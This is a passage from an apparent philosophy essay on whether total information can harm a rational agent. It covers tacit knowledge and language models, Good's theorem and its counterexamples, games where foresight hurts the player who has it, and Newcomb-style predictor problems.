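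Collective tacit knowledge comes from belonging to a group. Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that criticised the standard way of detecting the waves. One of them said it was professionally written, but the group decided not to pursue it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, and the paper looked like a typical attack on relativity. They knew they ran a small risk of ignoring another Einstein. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking to one another in small groups. Language models are not part of these conversations, so they should have the most trouble with new ideas, because people have written little about them.

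To test how models handle something new, Collins and Thorne adapted the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the others contain goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers her the remaining box. She should switch if she wants the car, because her first box has a 1/3 chance of containing it and the remaining box has a 2/3 chance. In the new version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models they asked in April 2025 recommended switching. Collins and Thorne also explained the original puzzle to people and collected 14 replies to the new version, but rejected four, including two that gave no explanation. The other ten all considered that the contestant might now prefer a goat, in which case keeping her first box gives her a 2/3 chance of getting one.

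Collins and Thorne think models will learn to answer this puzzle once people have written about it. ChatGPT got a version with glass doors wrong in 2023 but later got it right, and they suspect that it picked up the answer from online discussion or that its developers added it. They deny that this sort of success shows a new ability to reason, though they accept that better design and training can also improve models.

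The difference between the models and the people is striking, but it is weak evidence about tacit knowledge. Many books mention that goats give milk and cars need petrol, so the models failed to use knowledge that people have often written down. People who have just heard the original puzzle may also expect a catch in the new one. Better results from newer models wouldn't settle much either, because those models could have read about the puzzle or become better at reasoning. Harry Collins tried a version in which the goats left droppings on the way into the boxes. ChatGPT answered it perfectly, and he and Thorne admit that they don't know how.

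The physicists' decision about the paper is a better example of collective tacit knowledge. But they relied on the journal and the style because they could not read and check everything. An agent with total information would know whether the paper was right.

Collins and Thorne also mention greetings, which, unlike salutes, people have to vary to suit the occasion. Nobody could write a rulebook that covered every greeting. An agent with total information would not need one, because it would know how each person would take each greeting on each occasion. This knowledge would not make it a member of the group, but that seems to be a fact about its relationships rather than a gap in what it knows.

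### Farmer's wider definition of omniscience

Daniel Farmer's *Defining Omniscience* (2010) gives a stronger reason to think that total information leaves out something social. It draws on feminist philosophers who think that some knowledge does not consist in knowing that something is so. If they are right, a being could know every true proposition and still not be omniscient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the ideas Farmer uses: Lorraine Code discusses knowing other people through personal relationships, Vrinda Dalmiya holds that caring for someone leads us to acknowledge that person as separate from ourselves, and Alison Jaggar argues that emotions help people gain knowledge.

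Emotion is the easiest of these to fit into total information. Rosa may first notice that she is working for nothing because she is angry. Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, ask whether oppressed people might have an affective advantage as well as an epistemic one. But if anger only helps Rosa to discover a truth, an agent that already knows the truth does not need the anger. The agent would be missing something only if the emotion were part of the knowledge itself.

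Personal relationships are harder to account for. Rosa's sister knows her well. An agent with total information knows every fact about Rosa that her sister knows, such as that she hums when she is worried, and many that her sister doesn't. But if the agent has never met Rosa, we would not normally say that it knows her. Similarly, a biographer who has read all of a dead poet's letters doesn't claim to have known the poet.

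One could reply that the sister has a relationship with Rosa that the agent lacks, and that a relationship isn't knowledge. The sister also knows how to comfort Rosa, but that may be a skill, like riding a bicycle. Farmer's view requires something more than the facts, the skill and the relationship, and it is not obvious what that would be. The traditional definition at least gives a clear test, since we can ask of any true proposition whether the being knows it. Linda Zagzebski thinks that God has omnisubjectivity, which she compares to perfect empathy. But she thinks it follows from God's omniscience, so she does not need to change the definition.

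Still, the ordinary use of "know" supports Farmer's view, and it would be odd to call a being all-knowing if it didn't know anybody. To know Rosa in this sense, the agent would have to spend time with her, and she would have to let it get to know her. She might find that difficult if the agent already knew everything she could tell it.

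## Why free information should not hurt a rational agent, and when it can

The usual view in the theory of rational choice is that an agent with total information could not do better by knowing less. If information is free and a person reasons well, she should expect to do at least as well by learning more before she chooses. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967, and philosophers now call it Good's theorem. Pettigrew (2024) reports in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, a book-length treatment of the subject, that Janina Hosiasson had already proved the result in 1931 and that Frank Ramsey had worked it out in notes he never published.

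### The horse race and the proof

In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth illustrates the theorem with a race between two horses, A and B. Suppose a woman thinks they are equally likely to win. She can bet on either horse, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or she can choose not to bet. Before she decides, she can listen to an accurate weather forecast. She thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely, and that A has a 3/4 chance of winning in the rain and B has a 3/4 chance in the sun. The table gives the expected value of each option, treating a dollar as one unit of utility.

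| Option | If it will rain | If it will be sunny | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on A | 1/4 | −5/4 | −1/2 |
| Bet on B | −5/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| Play safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she chooses now, she has to pick one row, and the best average is 0. If she listens first, she can bet on A if she hears rain and on B if she hears sunshine, with an expected utility of 1/4 either way. The value of information is the gain in expected utility from learning something before choosing, so the forecast is worth 1/4 to her.

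The general proof works the same way. Let EU(a) be the expected utility of an act a by her present probabilities, and let EU(a | E) be its expected utility given that E is true. Suppose she will learn exactly one of E₁, E₂, ..., Eₙ. Good's theorem is that

Σₖ p(Eₖ) · maxₐ EU(a | Eₖ) ≥ maxₐ EU(a)

Let a* be the act that is best by her present probabilities. After learning Eₖ she can still choose a*, so the best act available to her then is at least as good as a*:

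maxₐ EU(a | Eₖ) ≥ EU(a* | Eₖ)

Multiplying both sides by p(Eₖ) and summing over k turns the left side into the left side of the theorem. The right side becomes EU(a*), because an act's expected utility now is the average of its expected utilities after each thing she might learn. EU(a*) is the maximum on the right of the theorem. If she has some chance of learning something that makes another act better than a*, learning is strictly better than not learning.

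In words, the average of the maximums is at least as great as the maximum of the averages. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* reverses this in one sentence, although its reasoning relies on the correct version.

Because the theorem is about averages, a person can still be unlucky. Pettigrew imagines someone who thinks it is equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying indoors is worth 8 to him in any weather, and going out is worth 14 in the sun, 6 in the wind and 1 in the rain, so he plans to stay in. Then he learns that it isn't raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so he goes, and finds that it is windy. He gets 6 when he would have had 8. He was still right to find out whether it was raining, because before he knew the answer he could expect

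2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 8 ≈ 9.3

### What the proof assumes

The proof needs several assumptions about the information and about the person who receives it:

- The information is true and free, and learning it doesn't change what she can do or how good each act would be in each state of the world.
- She chooses the act with the highest expected utility.
- She has a single, precise probability for each state.
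- The things she might learn form a partition, which means that exactly one of them is true in each state, and she learns that one.
- She is certain that she will update by conditionalization, the rule that after learning E, one's new probabilities equal one's old probabilities given E. She is also certain that she will then choose the best act by her new probabilities.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms uses a scene from an Abbott and Costello film to show how getting information can change the world. Costello has to keep a match dry, and when Abbott asks whether he is sure it is dry, he replies that he lit it a little while ago to check. Learning who the murderer is can also spoil a crime novel, and a rival or predictor may act differently because of what someone knows. The other assumptions concern the person herself and the form of her evidence, and each can fail even if nobody else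 reacts to what she learns.

### Aversion to risk

Suppose someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets and can choose between lotteries L1 and L2, or between L3 and L4.

| Ticket drawn | L1 pays | L2 pays | L3 pays | L4 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 2 to 11 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2, because L1 is safe, but prefer L4 to L3, because neither of those is safe. Maurice Allais described such preferences in 1953. Nobody who maximises expected utility can hold both preferences, however they value money, because the two choices differ only in what tickets 12–100 pay, and within each choice both lotteries pay the same on those tickets.

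Lara Buchak has proposed a theory on which both preferences are rational. A person starts with the worst outcome of an option and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is her probability of getting at least that improvement. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person gives improvements less weight, for example by using r(p) = p². L1 is then worth 1,000 to her, and L2 is worth

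0 + 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 990.1

so she prefers L1.

Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, explain why this person would rather not find out whether her ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, L2 gives her a 10/11 chance of $2,000, which is worth about 1,653 to her, so she will switch to L2. If it isn't, both lotteries pay $1,000. Finding out before she chooses therefore gets her what L2 would have paid, which she now values at 990.1. She would pay up to $9.90 not to be told. Buchak's explanation is that relevant evidence nearly always carries some risk of misleading people. If this woman has ticket 1, learning that it is among the first eleven will cost her $1,000, because she will switch to L2. For people who maximise expected utility, the likely benefits always outweigh this risk, but they may not for someone who gives more weight to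 bad outcomes.

She could avoid the problem by deciding on L1 now and sticking to it whatever she hears, which philosophers call resolute choice. The information can then neither hurt nor help her, and Campbell-Moore and Salow call this defence of the value of evidence somewhat trivial. Buchak suggested another defence, that avoiding evidence might be a sensible way for a cautious person to pursue her goals, yet still be a mistake if she cares about having accurate beliefs. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this fails too, because a cautious person who cares only about accuracy may do better to avoid some evidence. They leave open whether this is a reason to think that such caution is irrational.

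Pettigrew traces Good's theorem to Leonard Savage's Sure-Thing Principle, which the cautious woman breaks. Savage described a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Democrats would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Republicans would. Savage thought he should therefore buy it without knowing who will win. Pettigrew applies the principle to learning: whatever a person learns, she will think her new choice at least as good as the one she would have made without the information, so she should prefer to learn. The woman with the ticket would find L2 at least as good as L1 whichever answer she got, yet she takes L1. That looks odd, but she can reply that she likes L1 because it guarantees her $1,000 whatever the ticket, and that she loses sight of this advantage if she considers the two groups of tickets separately. People who find the guarantee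 important in itself have a reason to reject the Sure-Thing Principle, and with it Good's theorem.

### Imprecise probabilities

A person with little evidence may not have a precise probability for a claim. Many philosophers think she can rationally have a range instead. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, describe two urns, X and Y, which hold ten marbles each. There are ten black and ten white marbles in all, but she has no idea how they are divided between the urns. Someone will toss a fair coin to choose an urn and then draw a marble from it. She can take a bet that gains her 3 if the marble is black and loses her 1 if it is white. Black has a probability of 1/2, since any shortage of black marbles in one urn means extra ones in the other. The bet is therefore worth

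1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 1 = 1

Now suppose she can find out which urn the coin toss selected. Whichever it is, she has no idea how many of its marbles are black, so her probability for black widens from 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this dilation. The bet's expected value now ranges from −1 to 3. If her rule is to choose the option with the best minimum expected value, she will refuse the bet and get 0. She can foresee this, so she would pay up to 1 not to find out. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld had earlier given cases of this kind. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, also argue that people with imprecise probabilities are sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant.

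Bradley and Steele compare the woman to a committee. Mrs Black thinks all the black marbles are in X, and Mr White thinks they are all in Y. If either of them were in charge, they would want to know which urn it was, because they would then know whether to bet. But they will disagree whichever urn it is, and the committee's rule will make it refuse the bet. Both members therefore vote against finding out, because of how the committee would use the information.

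Bradley and Steele replace the rule with a more permissive one, which lets a person choose any option unless another is better by every probability in her range. Under this rule, she may pay to avoid free evidence, but she never has to. This saves only part of Good's theorem, since we might have hoped that rationality would forbid paying for ignorance. But the result suggests that the woman avoids the evidence because she chooses so cautiously after learning it, and not just because her probabilities are imprecise.

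### Evidence that a person cannot identify

If the possible pieces of evidence form a partition, a person who has learned one of them can in principle work out which it was and what she would have learned otherwise. Pettigrew gives a simple example in which she can't. The numbers 1 to 4 are arranged in a circle, so that 4 is next to 1, and each is equally likely to be the true one. She will learn that it is one of three numbers, the true one and its two neighbours, but not which. If it is 2, she learns that it is 1, 2 or 3. She can bet on odd or on even, gaining 4 if she is right and losing 6 if she is wrong.

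Without looking, she should refuse both bets. But if the number is 2 and she learns that it is 1, 2 or 3, two of these are odd, so she thinks a bet on odd is worth

2/3 × 4 − 1/3 × 6 = 2/3

She takes it and loses 6. The same happens with every number, because its neighbours always have the opposite parity. She can predict this, so she should refuse to look.

A clever person would notice that she learns "1, 2 or 3" only when the number is 2, and would then bet correctly. So the example works only if she can't tell exactly what she has learned. Some philosophers think evidence from our senses is often like this. In *The Value of Biased Information*, Das (2023) imagines someone about to look at and smell a wall. She is 99 per cent sure that it is red and made of sandalwood. The other possibilities, each with a 0.5 per cent chance, are a white sandalwood wall under red light and a red wall of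 ordinary wood with sandalwood perfume on it. If she sees that the wall is red, Das takes her evidence to include the fact that it is red. If the light deceives her, she learns only that the wall is sandalwood, but she can't tell that she has failed to learn its colour.

When she enters the room, her confidence that the wall is both red and sandalwood rises from 0.99 either way, to 1 if it is both and to about 0.995 if it isn't. Suppose she can choose between a bet that pays 1 if the wall is both and nothing otherwise, and a sure payment of 0.9925. Before entering, she values the bet at 0.99, so she prefers the sure payment. After entering, she will certainly prefer the bet. Entering before she chooses therefore means giving up a sure 0.9925 for a bet she now values at 0.99, so she should choose before she enters.

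This is a small loss, but it is an exception to the theorem if Das is right about evidence. Someone might reply that she learns only that the wall looks red and smells of sandalwood. She would learn that in all three cases, so her confidence would stay at 0.99 and she would keep the second bet. But this reply implies that we never learn by looking that a wall is red, only that it looks red, and many philosophers find that hard to accept.

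The theorem can hold even when the evidence does not form a partition. Das reports John Geanakoplos's result that free evidence is never harmful if it meets three conditions: it is always true, people who have it also have evidence that they have it, and whenever two possible pieces of evidence could both be true, one entails the other. The wall example fails the last condition, because "it is sandalwood" and "it is red" could both be true of the wall, but neither entails the other.

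### Doubt about one's own reasoning

A person may also doubt that she will reason well about what she learns. Neth's example is Ann, who can bet on the second of two tosses of a coin. She doesn't know whether the coin is biased, and thinks that if the first toss lands heads, the second has a 2/3 chance of doing so too. She can refuse to bet, bet at even stakes of 1, or make a very risky bet that gains her 2 if she is right and loses her 10 if she is wrong. If she sees the first toss land heads and reasons well, she will make the even bet on heads, which is worth 1/3. But she thinks there is a probability ε that she will get carried away, become almost certain of another head and make the very risky bet. By her present lights that bet is worth

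2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 10 = −2

and the same goes for tails. Seeing the first toss is therefore worth

(1 − ε)/3 − 2ε

which is less than nothing if ε is above 1/7. (Neth has her become exactly 90 per cent sure, at which point the two bets are equally attractive, so the example needs her to be slightly surer than that.)

Ann may always reason perfectly, but Neth argues that she shouldn't be certain she will, because whether she conditionalizes is a fact about how her mind works. She might have a stroke, or she might know that her friends tend to see patterns in coin tosses. Neth adds that an AI agent, or any other physical agent, could malfunction too. He proves that if an agent's errors are unrelated to which act is best, any doubt about conditionalizing makes free information harmful for some set of bets. That doesn't mean it will often be harmful. If Ann thinks she has only a 1 in 20 chance of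 getting carried away, she should still look at the first toss.

Neth thinks this explains several kinds of deliberate ignorance. Someone may decline a medical test because a slightly raised result, still in the normal range, would alarm her more than it should. A teacher may mark exams without names because he fears he would give too much weight to a student's earlier grade. Even if he would in fact disregard the names, he might prefer not to see them because he couldn't be sure he would. Good noticed in 1974 that his argument does not apply when one person decides whether another should learn something. Ann treats her future self rather like another person, whose judgement she has to predict.

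Skyrms shows that the theorem holds for much looser kinds of learning than conditionalization. A glimpse of something in poor light, for example, may make a claim more probable without making any claim certain. All he needs, roughly, is that the person now trusts the change she is about to undergo:

P(q | her later probability for q will be x) = x

Skyrms's version of the theorem requires that if an agent supposes she will end up 80 per cent sure of rain, she is now 80 per cent sure of rain on that supposition. Ann does not meet this condition, because on the supposition that she will become almost certain of a second head, she now gives it only a 2/3 chance. Nor does the woman betting on the numbers, who knows that if she ends up thinking the number is probably odd, it is even. These cases therefore don't refute Skyrms's version of the theorem, but they show that it applies only when people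 can trust how they will react to what they learn.

Even for people who can't, ignorance may not be the best solution. Neth compares Ann to Odysseus, who knew that the Sirens' song would make him want to jump into the sea. His crew blocked their ears with wax, but he had them tie him to the mast so that he could listen. If Ann could have someone stop her from making the very risky bets, she could watch the first toss and expect to gain 1/3, however likely she was to get carried away. People can't always arrange to be restrained like this, but when they can, it is better than avoiding the information.

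### Information that settles everything

Most of these problems disappear if the information settles everything that matters to the choice. Suppose that an agent will learn the true state s. It can then choose an act that is best in that state, which we can call aₛ. For any other act a,

u(aₛ, s) ≥ u(a, s)

and this is true in every state. Whatever the world is like, an agent that knows the state does at least as well as it would have done by settling on any act in advance. Unlike Good's theorem, this involves no averaging, so there is no room for bad luck. In the horse race, a woman who knows the winner gets 1 whichever horse wins, compared with 0 for playing safe and an average of 1/4 for following the forecast.

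The cautious person with the lottery ticket should welcome this much information. If she knows her exact ticket number, she can take L2 when it is between 2 and 11, and otherwise take L1. She gets at least $1,000 for certain and has a 1 in 10 chance of $2,000, which is worth

1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 1,010

to her, more than the 1,000 she gets from L1 without knowing. The same holds for any cautious person of the kind Buchak describes. If the agent knows the state, its chance of getting at least any given amount is never lower than it would be with a fixed act, and r gives greater chances at least as much weight.

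Imprecise probabilities are not a problem either. If full information is at least as good in every state, its expected value is at least as high under every probability in the range, and so its lowest expected value is at least as high too. If the woman with the urns could see the colour of the marble, she would bet only when it was black, and could expect 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 instead of 1. Full information also solves the problem of unidentifiable evidence, because someone who learns exactly which state she is in learns something different in each state. The person betting on the numbers would win 4 every time.

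A risk-averse agent may have reason to avoid a small step towards full information, even if it has no reason to avoid learning a lot. The woman with the ticket, for example, would pay not to hear whether it was among the first eleven, but she would also pay to hear its exact number.

Total information may also leave some questions open. Lewis's two gods both sheltered from the storm, losing 1 each, because neither knew which of them he was. A god who thinks he is equally likely to be either could halve his expected loss by finding out first, since he would then shelter only if he was on the tallest mountain. Also, if Peter Geach was right that there is nothing to know about the future except present tendencies, nobody can know today which horse will win tomorrow. Suppose a machine has already determined whether the woman's ticket will be one of the first eleven, but won't pick the specific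 ticket until tomorrow. Total information would then include whether it is one of the first eleven, which she would pay not to know, but not which ticket it is, which she would like to know.

Doubt about one's own reasoning can also survive. In Neth's model a person becomes certain of whatever she learns, so if she learns that A will win, she has no further inference to get wrong. But the information might reach her in another form, such as the position of every particle in the horses, the jockeys and the track. She would then have to work out the winner, as the intelligence that Laplace imagined would. If she has a probability ε of getting it wrong and always bets on the horse she comes up with, she can expect

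(1 − ε) × 1 − ε × 2 = 1 − 3ε

She would do better with the weather forecast if she makes a mistake more than a quarter of the time, and better to stay at home if she makes one more than a third of the time. This is only because she trusts her answer completely. If she allowed for her mistakes, she would treat the answer as another forecast and bet only when that was worthwhile, and Good's theorem would apply to her again. Someone who knows every truth already knows the winner, so the problem arises only for agents that have the facts in one form and need them in another.

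### The costs of using information

Good's theorem assumes that information is free, but a physical agent has to spend time and energy to get and use it. Neth points out that nobody has to read every review before buying a vacuum cleaner, or think for long before braking at a red light. A person should look something up only if she expects the benefit to outweigh the time and energy it takes. Suppose working out the winner from the particles would take the woman at the racecourse so long that it cost her 0.90, while listening to the forecast would cost her 0.05. After these costs, she would gain 0.10 from the calculation and 0.20 from the forecast, so she should listen to the forecast even if she never makes a mistake in calculating.

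These drawbacks come mostly from using facts, not from having them. The woman could have the complete description of the particles without consulting it. Storage is a separate problem, since a machine needs some physical part of itself to record each thing it knows. The machine is also part of the world, so it presumably couldn't hold a separate record of every particle, including the ones that make up its memory. Even an incomplete record may take longer to search as it grows, which could be a reason to leave some facts out, though a good index would help, and a driver who knows the whole highway code doesn't go through it before she brakes.

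## Rivals and predictors that respond to what an agent knows

Good's theorem doesn't apply when other people change their behaviour because of what an agent knows. Their response may leave the agent in a worse situation, and the proof doesn't guarantee that making a better choice will make up for this.

### The paradox of omniscience

The political scientist Steven Brams argued in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983) that this can happen to a being that foresees everything its opponent does. His main example is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. The table uses the typical payoffs from *Elements of Game Theory* (2015), where 4 is a player's best outcome and 1 the worst. Olga is the omniscient player, and her payoff is listed before Pete's.

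| | Pete swerves | Pete drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Olga swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Olga drives on | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Pete knows that Olga will foresee his choice. If he decides to swerve, she will drive on and he will get 2. If he decides to drive on, she will swerve and he will get 4. So he drives on, and Olga gets 2, her second-worst outcome.

This happens only because Pete knows about her foresight. Treat the payoffs as amounts of utility, and suppose first that neither driver can foresee anything. One equilibrium, in which each does as well as possible given how the other behaves, is for each to swerve half the time, and each then averages 2.5. If Olga secretly acquires foresight, Pete still swerves half the time, and she averages

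½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3

Once he finds out, she gets 2. Her foresight gains her 0.5 while it is secret and costs her 0.5 when it is known.

The order in which they commit also matters. A driver who convinces a rational opponent that he will not swerve wins. An ordinary driver might have to throw his steering wheel out the window to be convincing, but Pete only has to make up his mind, because Olga can't mistake a real decision for a bluff. If she could visibly lock her own steering before he decided, he would swerve and she would get 4.

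Brams looked at all 78 games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes without ties. In six of them, including Chicken, a rival who knows that the other player is omniscient can use this to get his best outcome at her expense. In two more, he can keep her from getting her best outcome but gets only his second-best, although both would prefer another outcome that they can't reach. Brams (2007), in *Superior Beings*, adds that in many games a person could not tell whether she was playing against a superior being, because it would do no better than an ordinary player in its place.

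Brams proposed to resolve the paradox by letting the players take turns changing their choices. Suppose both drivers have started to swerve, for payoffs of 3 each. If Olga switches to driving on, Pete will switch too. She will then have to swerve to avoid the crash, which leaves her with 2. Olga foresees this and keeps swerving, and so does Pete, so each gets 3. But Brams also found games in which further moves do not help. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues that the paradox cannot be resolved in normal games, roughly those in which each player chooses once. He seems right about actual cars, since drivers cannot undo a collision. Brams's rules fit disputes in which both sides can still back down, such as a stand-off between two governments.

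### Other games in which information hurts

How much Olga loses in Chicken depends on which of its several equilibria the drivers would otherwise have reached. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, give a game without this complication. They study players who can find out another player's move by simulating that player, for example by running an AI agent's source code. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

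| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The column player does better with Left whatever the row player does, so the row player expects Left, chooses Down and gets 2. If the row player will see the column player's choice before replying, Left would lead her to play Down, giving the column player 1, while Right would lead her to play Up, giving the column player 2. The column player therefore chooses Right, and the row player gets 1. If looking is free, the old equilibrium remains possible alongside the new one. Paying the row player to look would eliminate the old equilibrium, so a small payment would leave her worse off.

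Businesses can face the same problem. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) describes two manufacturers of the same product. Suppose two bakers have no costs, and the price of a loaf is 12 minus the number of loaves they bake between them. If they decide at the same time, each bakes 4 and earns 16. If the second baker sees the first one's output before deciding, the first bakes 6, the second's best choice is to bake 3, and they earn 18 and 9. The second baker would like to threaten to bake 4 regardless. But once the first has baked 6, baking 4 would earn her only 8, so the first baker has no reason to believe the threat.

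The harmful information can also be about something other than a rival's move. A textbook example by the economist Martin Osborne works roughly like this. If a homeowner doesn't hire a builder, she gets 1 and he gets 0. If she hires him and he does the job properly, each gets 2. He could instead take one of two shortcuts, either of which leaves her with 0. One gives him 3, and the other gives him 0 because an inspector would catch it. If he can't tell which is which, a shortcut is worth 1.5 to him on average, so he does the job properly and she hires him. If she hears that he has found out, she expects him to take the safe shortcut and doesn't hire him, so she gets 1 and he gets 0 instead of 2 each.

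Kovařík and colleagues have a similar example about a startup that would earn each of two partners 100. The second partner protects her profit with a four-letter password. The first could steal it by guessing the password, but there are 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess would send him to jail. If he could foresee which password she would choose, he would steal the money, so she would refuse to join and neither would earn anything. An agent with total information knows everyone's passwords, so people would need some other reason to trust it before they went into business with it.

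Experts may also say less to people who know more, because what they are willing to reveal depends on what the listener already believes. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) proves that learning something before consulting a better-informed expert can leave the listener worse off, though not in some of the simplest cases.

Foresight can help both sides too. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice is deciding whether to let a company's AI assistant manage her savings. The company could earn each of them $25,000 honestly, or it could steal everything, so she stays away. If she can find out in advance what the assistant will do, the company has a reason to make it honest. They prove that when lack of trust in the player who can be simulated is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation that takes few enough resources allows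 an equilibrium that is better for both.

*Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) explains that extra information cannot hurt the player who gets it in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player wins what the other loses. Suppose Pete picks a number from 1 to 10, and Olga wins 1 if she guesses it and loses 1 if she doesn't. She loses 0.8 per round on average without foresight, but always wins if she can foresee his number. Even if Pete knows she can foresee it, he has no response that helps him.

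If a player foresees her rival's move and makes her best reply, she gets at least what she could have guaranteed herself without foresight. The most she can lose through foresight is whatever she would otherwise have gained above that amount. In Chicken, Olga can guarantee herself 2 by swerving, and she could hope for more only because Pete had his own reasons to be careful. In the equilibrium of a zero-sum game, however, a player gets exactly what she can guarantee, so foresight cannot make her worse off.

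In a zero-sum game, a player who keeps all her old information and adds to it will not be worse off. Bertschinger and colleagues prove a result that seems to conflict with this. In almost any game, including a zero-sum one, some small change in what a player observes will give her more information and a lower payoff. But they measure information with a single number, so a player can count as better informed when she gains a lot of information about something useless and loses a little about something important.

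### Early disclosure and insurance

In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that news can hurt people by arriving before they have insured themselves. Imagine that a flood will destroy one of two farmers' crops, and that each farmer is equally likely to be the victim. An undamaged crop is worth 100, and the utility of an amount of money is its square root. If they agree to share whatever survives, each gets 50 for certain, with a utility of √50 ≈ 7.07. If someone announces which farm will flood before they sign, the lucky farmer will refuse. Each farmer's expected utility, judged before the announcement, is then

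½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5

so both would pay to delay the news.

The result is different if only one farmer finds out and the other doesn't suspect it. She signs when her own farm will flood and refuses when it won't, which gives her an expected utility of

½ × √50 + ½ × √100 ≈ 8.54

If her neighbour knows that she knows, he will take her willingness to sign as proof that his own crop is safe and refuse, which puts her back at 5. An agent with total information would have trouble buying insurance for the same reason. However, the loss exists only from a standpoint at which the flood is still uncertain. A being that had always known its crop was safe would never have wanted insurance.

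### Predictors

Philosophers also discuss predictors, which respond to what an agent is going to do but, unlike Pete, usually have nothing to gain. In Newcomb's problem, a clear box contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a second, opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends the act that would cause the best results. It tells the agent to take both boxes, because the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't. Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the best expected result, given that the agent performs it. It tells the agent to take only the opaque box, because people who do so nearly always find $1,000,000 in it.

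*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* adds an offer to look inside the opaque box first, which the predictor has taken into account. Suppose its predictions are right 99 per cent of the time. An agent that follows the evidential theory and doesn't look takes the opaque box, and can expect

0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

If she looks, she will see either $1,000,000 or nothing, and in both cases taking the clear box as well gives her another $1,000. So she will take both, which the predictor will probably have foreseen, and can expect only

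0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

By the evidential theory, an agent should pay almost anything not to look inside the opaque box. An agent that follows the causal theory would take both boxes anyway, so it doesn't mind looking. The best policy to adopt before the predictor acts is to take only the opaque box, whatever one sees inside. An agent that could stick to this policy could look and still expect $990,000.

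A different case, called Rain, is a problem for the causal theory. An agent can take a black box or a white box, and may first look out of the window to see if it is raining. If a predictor expected her to look, it put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If it expected her not to look, it put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. She thinks the two predictions are equally likely. Without looking, she values the white box at ½ × $2 = $1 and the black box at $0.50, so she takes the white one. If she looks, she will conclude that the predictor probably expected it and take the black box. Beforehand, she values that plan at only ½ × $1 = $0.50, so she would pay up to 50 cents not to look. Her choice changes because she learns that she looked, whatever the weather. The evidential theory also recommends not looking, since with a nearly perfect predictor people who look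 get about $1 and people who don't get about $2.

In a third case, known as counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it has worked out that she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor asks for the money. On both the causal and the evidential theory she should refuse, because she now knows that paying will simply cost her $100. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

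½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Updateless decision theory, which according to Benson-Tilsen, in *UDT with Known Search Order*, was developed for problems like Newcomb's, tells an agent to follow the policy that was best before it learned anything.

An agent can defend paying on the grounds that agents who pay end up richer on average, or defend refusing on the grounds that it faces one actual outcome, tails, which paying can't change. This dispute is harder to apply to an agent with total information. If it has always known that the coin would land tails, paying never had an expected value of $4,950 from its perspective. To recommend paying, we would have to give it probabilities that it never had.

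### Making an act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, think that "look before you leap" is questionable even when looking is free, and they suggest different advice: make your act depend on the answer to a question whenever you can do so freely. Suppose a woman can bet on heads or tails. Making her bet depend on whether it rains tomorrow gives her four options:

- heads whatever the weather
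- heads if it rains, and tails if it doesn't
- tails if it rains, and heads if it doesn't
- tails whatever the weather

The first and last are the two bets she had to begin with. If M is her original set of options and M* the larger one, M is part of M*, so for any way V of scoring the options

max V(a) over M ≤ max V(a) over M*

An agent can't do worse by choosing from a longer list of options that includes everything on the shorter one. This requires only that her preferences be consistent enough to put on a numerical scale. She doesn't have to maximise expected utility or even learn the answer, since a computer could check it and place the bet for her.

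For a person who learns the answer and then chooses, the advice amounts to Good's theorem as long as she will make the choice she would have programmed beforehand. Ahmed and Salow had in mind people who are averse to risk or can't identify their own evidence, but the same idea explains the cases with predictors. An agent that could program its choice before looking into Newcomb's opaque box would pick "only the opaque box, whatever it contains". It would pick "pay if tails" before the toss in the counterfactual mugging.

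The advice needs more care when an agent has rivals. In a game of chicken, Olga could program her car to do the opposite of whatever Pete does, or to drive on regardless. If Pete sees the program before he chooses, she should program the car to drive on regardless, and he will swerve. But if he chooses first, knowing only that she will be able to respond to his move, he will drive on. Having more options then leaves her worse off. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that other people's behavior stays fixed.

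### Ignorance compared with commitment

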